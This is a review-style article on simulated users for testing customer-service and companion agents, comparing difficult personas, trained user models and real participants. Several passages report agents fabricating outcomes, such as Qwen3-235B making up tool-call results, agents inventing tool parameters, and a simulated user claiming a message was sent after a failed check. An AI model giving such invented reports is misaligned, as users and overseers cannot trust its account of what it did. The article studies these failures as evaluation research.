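| Benchmark | Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
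| MultiWOZ | GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| MultiWOZ | Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| MultiWOZ | Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| MultiWOZ | Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| τ-bench | GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| τ-bench | GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| τ-bench | Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
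| τ-bench | Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| τ-bench | Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Averaged over all ten rows, digressions lowered the success rate by 10.7 percentage points, incomplete messages by 6.7, unavailable requests by 4.9 and impatience by 4.4. The paper's figure of 29.1 percent for digressions is a relative drop. Differences of 3 or 4 points in a single row could easily be chance, but digressions and unavailable requests lowered the score in every row.

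The effect also depends on the agent. On MultiWOZ, Llama-3.1-70B beat Qwen3-30B by 14 points with cooperative customers, 6.5 with impatient ones and 22.5 with customers who sent incomplete messages. The researchers traced some of these losses to particular mistakes. When customers asked for unavailable services, Qwen3-235B more often made up the results of tool calls. Incomplete messages led agents on MultiWOZ to invent parameters for their tools, which rarely happened on τ-bench, where the agent has the full documentation in its prompt.

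Some of the drop in performance comes from the limit of 30 steps per conversation. All five agents apologized far more to impatient customers, which used up steps without advancing the task. GPT-4.1-nano tended to ignore digressions, which led customers to complain, and it often ran out of steps before finishing. A real shop might let such a conversation continue. The researchers also left out eight τ-bench tasks whose correct solution is a transfer to a human, because agents transferred difficult customers too readily. But transferring a furious customer may sometimes be good service.

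Prompting alone had a weaker effect. With customers who both digressed and sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini as the agent solved 76.1 percent of the MultiWOZ tasks under the full simulator and 87.6 percent under a simulator that was only given descriptions of these behaviors in its prompt. In both cases the customer usually gave all the necessary information on the first attempt, so missing information is unlikely to explain the difference.

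Cooperative simulators can also hide weaknesses that training creates. Shim and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model only on successful conversations with cooperative customers. It then solved 91.6 percent of tasks with cooperative customers, but 61.2 percent when customers asked for something unavailable. Training on a mixture of difficult customers raised the success rate for unavailable requests to 85.7 percent without lowering the rate for cooperative customers.

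### Anger, vagueness and confusion

A simulated customer can be difficult in several ways, which a test can vary separately. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of online-shop support, tried every combination of three traits: calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. A GPT-4o agent solved 58.3 percent of tasks when the customer was calm, patient and clear, and 40.0 percent when the customer was angry, impatient and vague. Averaged over pairs of customers that differed in only one trait, anger lowered the success rate by about 2 percentage points, impatience by 6 and vagueness by 8. With only 20 tasks, the effect of anger can't be distinguished from zero, and the researchers picked tasks on which the persona mattered, so the effect over a whole benchmark would probably be smaller. The ordering still makes sense, because a vague customer gives the agent less information, while an angry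 one can still state the order number clearly.

Simulated customers who are impatient, incoherent, skeptical or confused lower scores much further. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) argues that small shifts towards impatience, incoherence or skepticism can sharply reduce an agent's performance. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra and colleagues, 2026) uses that paper's simulated customers to stress-test an agent built on Gemma-4-31B, one trait at a time. In the retail domain of τ²-bench, the agent solved 65.0 percent of the tasks with the ordinary simulator, 22.5 percent with an incoherent customer, 20.0 percent with a confused one, and 15.0 percent with either a skeptical or an impatient one. In the airline domain, its score fell from 65.0 percent to between 35.0 and 40.0 percent. The tests used only 40 retail and 20 airline tasks, but a drop of more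 than 40 points in retail is too large to be chance.

Impatience lowered this agent's retail score by 50 points, while Shim and colleagues' version of it lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on τ-bench by less than one point. The agents and benchmarks differ, but the word "impatient" is clearly too vague to define a test condition. A prompt that makes a customer incoherent or confused also doesn't guarantee that the customer eventually states every requirement, so some of the failed tasks may have been impossible.

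### Why a lower score may not be a better test

A difficult simulator can be as unrealistic as an easy one. If a simulated customer never revealed the order number, every agent would score zero and the test would be useless. When a more difficult simulator lowers an agent's score, the drop shows that the agent is sensitive to something in the simulator's behavior. Whether the lower score is closer to the one the agent would get with real customers depends on how often they behave that way.

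If a share $w_k$ of customers shows behavior *k*, and the agent succeeds with them at rate $s_k$, its overall success rate is

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

On τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded with 45.5 percent of cooperative customers and 39.5 percent of digressing ones. The lower figure comes from an experiment in which every customer digresses, which is a good way to find a weakness but does not predict performance in service well. If one customer in ten digressed and the rest were cooperative, the overall rate would be 44.9 percent.

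Shim and colleagues' checks address part of the objection, since they make it unlikely that an agent failed for lack of information. They may also introduce a small bias, because the researchers discard a failure and rerun the task when the agent derails the conversation so badly that the customer never gets to state the whole request. The effect is probably minor, since about 90 percent or more of the conversations in their tests of combined behaviors passed the checks on the first attempt. Nine annotators also preferred these customers to the prompted ones in about 70 percent of comparisons, but that only ranks one simulator above another, without real customers as a reference.

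Chopra and colleagues instead used real conversations to decide how difficult the customers should be. They wrote a program that generates up to ten personas for each task and adds each one to the benchmark's normal prompt. The resulting simulated customers talk to a fixed agent, and the program is scored on human-likeness and coverage. A classifier measures human-likeness by estimating the probability that a conversation involved a real person, using 19 features such as message length, politeness and how early the customer gives identifying details. Coverage measures whether the personas together span the range of behavior found in people. A language model then rewrites the program to improve the score, and the cycle repeats up to 70 times.

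With Qwen3-Next-80B as the user model, this raised the average human-likeness of simulated retail customers from 0.11 to 0.78, compared with 0.95 for real people. In a blind test with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the user model, annotators judged the customer to be human in 80.4 percent of conversations with the new personas, 80.0 percent of those with real people and 46.5 percent of those with the default simulator.

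Words such as "frustrated" and "ridiculous" appeared at a rate of 0.008 in people's messages, 0.100 in the default simulator's and 0.012 in those of the new personas, so making the default simulator angrier would have moved it further from these people. Some friction does seem to come from the data, however. When the researchers started the search with only polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient traits, it still produced customers who withheld information and pushed back, and their human-likeness was as high as before.

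Matching people on 19 features doesn't ensure that the task stays solvable. In one retail task, the user, Yusuf Hernandez, wants to exchange a jacket and change his default address. One generated persona instructs the simulator to "forget" the address request and to answer "red half zip" if the agent asks whether there is anything else. Another has him misspell his e-mail address, and the classifier gave that version a 0.975 probability of being human. The standard text around each persona says that the goal and the private information do not change, so the simulator receives conflicting instructions. The search did little to prevent this, because neither part of its score rewards a customer for conveying the whole request. The starting program included an instruction to preserve all goals and facts when writing a persona, but the published example of an evolved program lacks it. A delivery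 check like the one in the non-collaborative simulator would catch such cases.

Live conversations also provide some evidence. Chopra and colleagues trained one Gemma agent on conversations with the default simulator and another on a mixture that included the new personas. Over 239 chats with 36 people, the agent trained with the default simulator succeeded in 29.5 percent and the one trained on the mixture in 36.4 percent. Training on the personas shouldn't help with people if the personas were merely strange. But the difference of about 7 points has a standard error of roughly 6, although the researchers estimate that the odds of success doubled when they compared similar tasks. Suggestion cards also offered participants a cooperative and a resistant reply, so the study's designers influenced how difficult the participants were.

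Studies with real participants can test whether a trait has the same effect outside the simulation. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) ran 2,000 simulated conversations, then user studies under the same conditions. The simulations appeared to model personality types relatively well, but may not have captured how strongly people react to the AI's visible attributes.

### Customers who may not want to buy

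Chopra and colleagues guided their retail and airline personas with the behavior of participants whom Zhou and colleagues had recruited to play customers with assigned goals. These participants could be curt or confused, but they had no reason to decide halfway through that they didn't want the product. A simulator that copies them therefore can't learn when customers lose interest.

Chen studied that decision with 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Payment records show that 793 of the customers paid and 1,997 did not. Chen cut each buyer's conversation at the first payment so that service chat after the purchase would not reveal the outcome.

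The comparison stops a real conversation at about 30, 60 and 90 percent of the customer's messages. At each point, the simulator receives the customer's profile and the real conversation so far, and writes the next message. Another language model then classifies the real and the simulated message on the same scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The error at that point is

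$$D = \text{stage of simulated message} - \text{stage of real message}$$

A positive value means the simulated customer is too keen. Both messages follow the same history, so the difference doesn't come from an agent saying different things to the two customers.

With Claude as the user model, the average error in 374 conversations was 0.40 stages for people who didn't buy and 0.09 for people who did. Among the non-buyers, 25.1 percent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of simulated ones. The share classed as considering was 21.9 percent for real messages and 40.1 percent for simulated ones. For example, one real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked "How much?" The share classed as deciding was 4.3 percent in both, so the simulation didn't exaggerate how often people were about to buy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced nearly the same errors.

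The simulation of buyers was less accurate than their small average error suggests, because the share of "considering" messages rose for them too, from 33.7 to 46.6 percent. The method also needs a real message for comparison, so it doesn't capture the moment when customers stop replying.

The gap between real and simulated customers was widest after a sales pitch. Real customers were considering the purchase in 45.3 percent of their replies, and simulated ones in 75.2 percent. After a neutral question from the agent, the figures were 3.5 and 4.7 percent. A developer who tunes a sales agent using these simulated customers would therefore overestimate how well pitching works.

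Chen then changed the prompt to allow the simulator to be uninterested, perfunctory or impatient. The error for non-buyers fell from 0.40 to 0.10, but the error for buyers went from 0.09 to −0.19, meaning simulated buyers were now too reluctant. The difference between the groups hardly changed (from 0.30 to 0.29). Chen concludes that a prompt can't fix the problem because the simulator lacks information about who should lose interest.

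That conclusion goes too far, because even a perfect simulator would show such a difference. Real customers know how interested they are, but the simulator is given only the profile and the conversation so far. Suppose that after identical conversations, half of the customers say they are busy and never pay (stage 0), while the other half consider the offer and later pay (stage 3). A perfect simulator would also give each reply half the time. Its average stage would be 1.5, so it would look 1.5 stages too keen compared with the non-buyers and 1.5 stages too reluctant compared with the buyers.

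The instructed simulator's errors have the same pattern. About half the customers in Chen's sample didn't buy, compared with 72 percent of the service's customers. With buyers and non-buyers weighted by their real shares, the average error falls from about 0.31 stages with the ordinary prompt to 0.02 with the new one. So the instruction may have made simulated customers lose interest about as often as real ones, although an average can't show whether they do so at the right moments. The evidence that the default simulated customer is too keen is much stronger, at least for this service. Chen notes that indirect refusals such as "busy" partly reflect local manners, and that the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

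### Information the agent has to earn

Chen suggests controlling a simulator's cooperativeness with a separate model of the customer's willingness. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for AI companions, which people talk to for company and emotional support. What the simulated user reveals depends on how the agent has behaved.

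Each portrayed user has a list of things to say, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. A hidden level from 0 to 4 determines how deep the user may go, and only level 4 unlocks the deepest items. In every turn, the agent's reply falls into one of eight classes, which change the level as follows (the last row combines two classes):

| Agent's reply | Effect on the level |
|---|---|
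| Names or reflects the user's feeling accurately | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
| Keeps this up for at least two exchanges | Rises to 3 if it was 2 |
| Also stays with a confided feeling without avoiding it or lecturing | Rises to 4 if it was 3 |
| Continues in the same supportive way | No change |
| Rushes into advice | No change, but the run of supportive replies starts again |
| Says something bland | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
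| Judges, lectures or touches a sore point | Falls by one, and the user becomes guarded |

Unlocking an item only allows the user to mention it. If the user always did, the agent would get the same information slightly later.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that uses this gate, illustrates it with a woman who is terrified of her coming wedding. If the agent says that this is a lot to carry and that it is there for her, the level stays the same. If it suggests that she sees marriage as giving up her own say, she answers that her biggest fear is losing control of her life. If it cheerfully assures her that the couple will be happy, she withdraws and says only "mm." An agent can't get her to reveal her fears just by asking many questions.

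These rules are precise enough for others to reproduce, but they are the designers' choices. At level 4, a bland reply lowers the level by three and a judgmental one by one, and people who have just confided something may not react that way. The rules couldn't be learned from real conversations either, because raters judged the companion agent to be good in only 2.28 percent of those available for training, which left few examples of a user opening up to a good agent. The researchers had to generate conversations that followed the gate, and a simulator trained without them showed almost no gating.

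The gate affects which agents look best. When Liu, He and colleagues removed each persona's gate instructions from the training data, the ranking of 12 companion agents changed more than it did when they reran the original simulator with a new random seed. The agents' individual scores did not detectably change. Replacing the trained simulator with a prompted GPT-5.1 raised every score but barely changed the ranking. The released simulator's results correlate at 0.993 with the published CompanionBench leaderboard. Since that leaderboard also comes from a simulated user with this gate, the correlation shows that the results are reproducible but is little evidence of how real users would rank the agents.

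Every CompanionBench conversation lasts exactly 20 turns, so even a user whom the agent has repeatedly lectured can only become guarded, not leave early.

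## Whether a more capable model makes a better simulated user

Customers also differ in technical skill. Someone who calls about a dead phone may have changed its network settings many times, or may never have opened the settings menu. A test can vary this skill by changing the description of the simulated user. The skill described is separate from the capability of the model playing the user, since a very strong model can play a customer with no technical knowledge and a weak one can play a network engineer.

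Using a more capable user model or portraying a more skilled user can move an agent's score up or down. A weak user model may forget a budget limit, approve the wrong item or report something that didn't happen. In a telephone conversation that Jain and Sandhu reproduce, Gemma-26B reported that a picture message had been sent ("Oh! It worked!") although the last check had returned a failure. An agent that relies on such a report stops too early. A strong user model is more likely to state the user's requirements consistently and catch the agent's mistakes, but it may also work out why the phone has no signal and name the cause, so the agent no longer has to diagnose it. A skilled portrayed user describes the fault precisely and gets each step right the first time, but one who changed several settings before calling may give the agent a harder problem.

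### Whether a weak model can stand in for an unskilled customer

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the user model in τ-bench may reason or calculate badly, lose track of a long conversation or stray from its instructions. They argue that these limits may reflect the real world, where users vary widely in skill and knowledge, and that the agent is responsible for handling them. One of their examples is the customer who approved the wrong desk lamp without checking its features.

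The defence works when the simulator lacks information that a real customer would also lack. Yusuf Rossi's simulator agreed to exchange the keyboard alone because its instructions didn't mention that the shop allows only one exchange per order. Real customers don't know such rules either, and a stronger user model with the same instructions would lack the same information.

This defence works less well for the lamp. The customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with an AC adapter. An inexperienced shopper may not know the catalogue but does know what they want, whereas this simulator failed to check the agent's choice against its own instructions. People also skip that check when they are in a hurry or trust the agent, but there is no reason to expect them to skip it as often as GPT-4 did, or on the same tasks. The defence also leaves the designer without control over the customer's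 skill, which would increase whenever someone upgraded the user model.

If small models failed the way unskilled people do, their conversations should at least look human. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this by comparing conversations in which several models played τ-bench customers with those that Zhou and colleagues had collected from real participants. The agent succeeded with 63.6 percent of the real people and with 82.4 to 84.4 percent of the customers played by three frontier models. Its success rate was 14.9 points below the human figure with Qwen3.5-9B and 16.0 points below it with Qwen3.5-4B, both small general-purpose models.

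In the table below, the four behavior scores measure how close a simulator's averages are to the participants', with 100 meaning identical. The calibration error is the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, averaged over groups of tasks of similar difficulty.

| User model | Style | Giving information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
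| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 89.8 | 74.5 | 82.8 | 0.188 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 59.8 | 85.7 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 0.192 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1 | 88.5 | 70.4 | 60.5 | 0.208 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.9 | 64.6 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 0.174 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 40.2 | 66.2 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 0.169 |

Both small models behave less like people than all three large ones do on every measure. Their calibration errors are about as large as those of the frontier models, but in the opposite direction. A test that used a small model for half its customers and a frontier model for the other half would therefore score the agent at about 66 percent, close to the figure with human customers, even though none of the simulated customers would behave like a person.

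The participants were a general pool of adults, so the study doesn't show whether the small models resemble the least experienced among them. A result from RealUserSim, a benchmark built on 600 real conversations with ChatGPT, suggests they don't. The benchmark measures how often a simulated user shows the same technical competence as the real one. Phan and colleagues found a match in 95.1 percent of cases with GPT-5.5 and in 59.8 percent with each of the two small Qwen models. These figures cover users of all skill levels, so they don't show how well the models simulate novices in particular.

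The exact gaps are also uncertain because Phan and colleagues attribute the 63.6 percent to a GPT-5.5 agent, but Zhou and colleagues measured it with GPT-5.2. If the simulated customers talked to GPT-5.5, part of the frontier models' excess comes from the stronger agent, and the small models lower the score by more than 15 or 16 points.

### The librarian and the office administrator

A designer can instead keep the user model strong and describe an unskilled customer. In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues did this with an anxious retired librarian, and they also included an office administrator who is at ease with phones. Oddly, agents did about as badly with no persona as with the librarian, or even worse.

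Chance could explain this. Each of the 114 telephone tasks has only one persona setting, so the three groups contain different tasks, about 38 each. An agent built on GPT-4.1 solved 34 percent of the tasks overall. If the persona had no effect, the difference between two groups would still have a standard error of about

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.34 \times 0.66}{38}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points. Running each task four times hardly helps, because most of the luck lies in which tasks end up in which group. Some tasks need one action and others twelve, and agents built on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved almost none that needed more than seven. Barres and colleagues tested four agents, but all four faced the same pairing of tasks and personas, so a group with unusually hard tasks would have lowered all their scores. Running every task with every persona would remove the problem.

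Another possible explanation is the wording of the personas. A simulator playing the administrator is told to confirm that it has understood and to give detailed feedback on each instruction. A simulator without a persona receives only the general rules, which include disclosing information progressively. So agents may do better with the administrator because of the extra feedback rather than the administrator's skill with phones. In that case, a customer with no persona could easily be as hard to help as the librarian.

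The personas also leave the customer's practical abilities unchanged. In the librarian's description, terms like "APN" might as well be a foreign language, but the simulator can take out a SIM card and put it back with a single function call. A real person who is nervous about phones might struggle to find the SIM tray. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that τ²-bench doesn't explicitly model the gap between expert and novice. An agent helping a novice has to understand how that person pictures the problem and adapt its explanations, but they leave tests of this ability to future work.

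### Keeping quiet about what the model knows

A strong model that plays a novice has to hold back what it knows. In τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 plays the customer. When GPT-4.1 instead worked as the agent, with the company's policy, all the tools and no customer, it solved about half the telephone tasks. With the same resources, the simulated customer could therefore often have repaired the phone itself. To prevent this, the customer is given limited tools and is meant to use them only when the agent asks.

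Naous and colleagues tested whether models simulating a user would answer their own questions. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A user who wanted to know would have no answer to give. Over 2,000 questions, GPT-4o stayed in the user's role 38.9 percent of the time, compared with 80.2 percent for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Among Llama assistant models, the 8-billion-parameter model stayed in the role 63.3 percent of the time and the 1-billion-parameter model 77.6 percent. Any attempt to answer, right or wrong, counted as leaving the role, so the test measures how readily a model reverts to acting as an assistant rather than its knowledge.

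UserProxyBench shows a similar weakness in models newer than GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 18.4 US cents per conversation as the simulated customer, more than ten times as much as Gemma-31B at 1.75 cents, yet its overall fidelity score was lower. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Gemma-31B in retail and banking but lower in the telephone domain, where it also scored well below GPT-4.1-mini. A more capable model may be better at keeping complicated wishes in order but no better at waiting for the agent's questions. That would fit Jain and Sandhu's finding that simulators' ability to withhold information was almost unrelated to how well they met the other criteria.

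RealUserSim supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 almost always matched the real user's technical competence, but it matched the flow of information in only 65.0 percent of conversations and the pacing in 49.6 percent. A strong model can apparently imitate a real user's skill level and still give information at the wrong time.

### The claim that better assistants make worse simulators

Naous and colleagues go further and conclude that better assistants make worse simulators. Developers train assistants to give exhaustive, well-structured and unambiguous answers, whereas users often write as little as they can and clarify later. Part of the evidence is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

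$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Lower is better. On users' messages from PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations, the small Llama assistant had a perplexity of 20.8 and the large one 36.3, given a summary of what each user wanted.

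The two assistants come from different releases of Llama, which weakens this comparison. The larger model was already worse before assistant training at predicting users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT (48.1 against 29.1), so that training can't be the whole explanation.

Naous and colleagues also ran six behavioral tests. *Copying* is the overlap between the user's messages and the summary of the user's goal, so lower is better. *Ending* measures how well the model stops where the real user stopped. *Naturalness* is an AI detector's estimate that a human wrote the text. The last two rows show whether the model avoids answering its own question and whether it refuses when the assistant suggests doing something else.

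| Test | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-1b | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of first messages | 81.4 | 81.3 | 66.1 | 74.4 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| Copying (lower is better) | 15.7 | 24.0 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Ending | 3.5 | 3.5 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Naturalness | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| Keeping the user's role | 77.6 | 63.3 | 80.2 | 38.9 | 91.3 | 94.0 |
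| Keeping to the goal | 55.0 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 71.0 | 93.6 | 94.7 |

Each larger assistant beats its smaller relative on three of the six tests, in some cases by a tiny margin, though the paper's text lists only one win for the larger Llama and two for GPT-4o. These results support the weaker claim that a better assistant isn't reliably a better simulator. Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing 31 user models.

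### A model trained to be the user

In the same tests, the larger UserLM beat the smaller one on every measure. The difference lies in the training. Naous and colleagues started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, many of which came from prompt templates (one appeared in 81,196 conversations). GPT-4o then summarized what the user wanted in each remaining conversation, leaving out the details. The researchers chose this level of detail because a model can't be steered towards a task without a summary, but merely repeats a complete one.

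They then "flipped" each conversation, so that the model learned to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. A conversation with *K* user messages gives *K* + 1 training examples. In the first, the model sees only the summary and writes the opening message. In the rest, it also sees the conversation so far. In the last, it produces a marker that ends the conversation.

Training UserLM-8b worked better from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has no assistant training. The AI detector gave it a naturalness score of 80.2 when it was trained from a base model and 56.5 when it was trained from an assistant, compared with 90.2 for real users. Assistant habits are evidently hard to remove, even by training on more than a million examples of people writing as users.

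Naous and colleagues had a GPT-4o assistant attempt 65 short mathematics and programming tasks in conversation with different simulated users. The assistant scored 74.6 percent with GPT-4o as the user, 73.2 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 57.4 percent with UserLM-8b. The researchers consider the lowest score the most realistic.

However, part of the drop may come from faults in the simulation. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76 percent of the required information, compared with about 85 percent for GPT-4o, so the assistant more often had to work without a full description of the task. It also added demands that weren't in the original task, such as naming a Python function "rabbit" or avoiding certain built-in functions. A real user may well make such demands, but if the grading program calls the function by its original name, correct code could fail.

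The researchers also prevented UserLM-8b from ending the conversation and discarded any of its messages longer than 25 words, because longer ones tended to give away the whole problem. These restrictions caused some of its slow disclosure. No real people attempted the same tasks, so the experiment shows that the assistant's score changes with the simulated user, but not which score is closest to the one it would get with real people.

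Customer-service tests are harder for a simulator, and UserLM-8b had trouble with their complicated instructions. It also sounded more certain than real customers do. Zhou and colleagues found that it expressed certainty in 10.6 percent of its turns, compared with 1.0 percent for people, and uncertainty in 3.0 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for people.

Phan and colleagues tried to combine realism with role adherence. They first trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on 21.2 million examples of people's next messages. They then taught the models to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they trained the models on 24 simulation tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and learns from a score.

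One of these tasks is a customer-service scenario in which the simulator has to show one of 13 awkward behaviors, such as judging an answer by a standard it never mentioned, or adding requirements after the agent has made progress. A third of the examples call for no such behavior. The reward is

$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

where *e* scores whether the behavior appears, *p* its timing, *n* its naturalness and *c* its consistency with the scenario. The reward is halved if the simulator describes the behavior instead of showing it. Consistency makes up only a tenth of the maximum, so the simulator loses little by contradicting its instructions if it does everything else well. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward doesn't guarantee that a conversation satisfies every constraint.

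On the τ-bench tasks, MIMESIS-9B had a calibration error of 0.069, compared with 0.137 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.188 for GPT-5.5. Different groups of real people differed from one another by 0.081. A simulator trained on real users' messages can therefore still be useful for scripted tasks. But the confusion over which agent was used affects this comparison too. If MIMESIS-9B talked to GPT-5.5 while the people talked to GPT-5.2, a match in success rates could mean that MIMESIS-9B is harder to serve than the people were.

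### Agents trained with more realistic users

Developers also use simulated users to train agents, which provides another test of a simulator's quality. If the simulator behaves like real users, an agent trained with it should serve real users better. Suh, Raj and colleagues ran this test with people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, keeping the judges and scoring rules the same. Some simulators were ordinary assistants prompted to play a user. Another was the same 14-billion-parameter model after training on users' messages from WildChat.

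In the study, 283 participants worked on blog posts, stories and personal statements. Each saw the replies of two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better one each time. The results, with 95 percent confidence intervals, were:

| Comparison | Share of choices won |
|---|---|
| Trained with a role-playing model, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% (46.5–54.9) |
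| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% (54.3–61.8) |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with a role-playing model | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) |

Training an assistant with the role-playing model brought no detectable benefit for people, although the judges' score for its conversations with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored almost the same, 88.7, when it talked to the role-playing model. When both talked to the fine-tuned simulator instead, the assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Training with the role-playing model had apparently prepared its assistant for only a narrow kind of customer.

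Suh and colleagues also varied the size of the user model and tested the resulting assistants on 1,024 held-out tasks from real conversations. Switching to a larger and newer role-playing model, Qwen3-32B, gave no significant improvement. The assistant trained with it won 52.3 percent of comparisons against the one trained with the original role-playing model, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Size did help fine-tuned simulators, as the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter version beat the one trained with the 7-billion-parameter version in 61.5 percent of comparisons. Together with the results for the two sizes of UserLM, this suggests that a more capable model makes a better simulated user once it has learned from real users, but that capability alone helps little.

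It is less clear that this holds for customer service. The assistants in this study were small and used no tools, and Suh and colleagues name τ-bench as a setting for future work. On the held-out tasks, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the simplest role-playing one was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics and coding, where an answer is either right or wrong. A τ-bench task also has one correct result, but the agent must get the details it needs from the customer, so the quality of the simulator may matter more than it does in mathematics.

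Phan and colleagues trained agents with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS-9B as the simulated user. They then tested the agents in eight interactive environments, three of which were not used in training, with nine other simulated users, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The average score was 26.10 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.54 after training with MIMESIS-9B, and the MIMESIS-9B agent scored higher with all nine simulated users. These results are weaker evidence than nine independent successes because all nine comparisons appear to involve the same two trained agents, so a lucky training run would improve every result. The test shows that the MIMESIS-9B agent copes better with unfamiliar simulators, but it had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether that agent serves people better.

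## Simulated customers compared with real people

Two research groups have replaced τ-bench's simulated users with real people, keeping the agent, the tasks and the grading program the same. In the larger study, Zhou and colleagues had 451 people attempt all 165 retail and airline tasks with an agent built on GPT-5.2, then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. Three separate groups of participants each covered every task, producing 495 conversations in total, so the researchers could compare people with other people as well as with simulators.

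The participants were US adults with a median age of 37, recruited through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. Each read the customer's instruction beside a chat window, played the customer, and typed a stop command when the matter seemed finished. The window also showed some of the agent's tool use, which a τ-bench simulator never receives. Afterwards the participants filled in a survey about the agent.

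GPT-5 then scored each conversation on how well the participant had played the role and how carefully they had answered the survey, and the researchers kept only those that passed. One researcher checked this filter by judging 51 conversations by hand, and agreed with 34 of GPT-5's 36 passes but would also have passed 6 of the 15 conversations it rejected. Some filtering is reasonable because not every paid participant makes an effort, but this filter also removes people who misread the task or invented a detail, and it apparently wasn't applied to simulated customers. The filter therefore probably raised the agent's measured success rate with people somewhat.

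### Four measures of behavior

Zhou and colleagues compared simulated and real customers on four aspects of behavior: communication style, the pattern in which they give information, clarification, and reaction to errors. Each measure combines several simple counts. If a behavior has the rate *M* for a simulator and *H* for people, the score for that behavior is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

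It is 100 if the two rates are equal and 0 if only one group shows the behavior. The table gives one example for each measure. The GPT-5-mini figures come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Measure | Example | People | Simulator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% (GPT-5-mini) | 6 |
| Information pattern | Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% (GPT-5-mini) | 85 |
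| Clarification | Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | 67 |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change the request or the approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) | 61 |

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and, when asked which order it was, "I am not sure". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered the same question in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, order and refund method in a single message. The participant needed eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o.

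A cooperative customer doesn't always make the agent's job easier. In one airline task, the agent opened a booking that wasn't the customer's trip from New York to Chicago. The human participant replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologized, said it wasn't sure which booking was right, and asked the agent to add three bags to the wrong one anyway. The agent did so, which presumably left the final database incorrect.

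The scores are rough. They depend on the ratio of two rates, so a tiny difference in a rare behavior can affect a score as much as a large difference in a common one. For example, people asked the agent to clarify something in 0.8 percent of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, so it scored 0 on that behavior. The scores also compare averages, so a simulator that behaves the same way in every conversation can still score well. The reaction measure is the least certain, because the program searches all of the customer's messages for particular phrases without checking whether the agent has made an error.

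### The User-Sim Index

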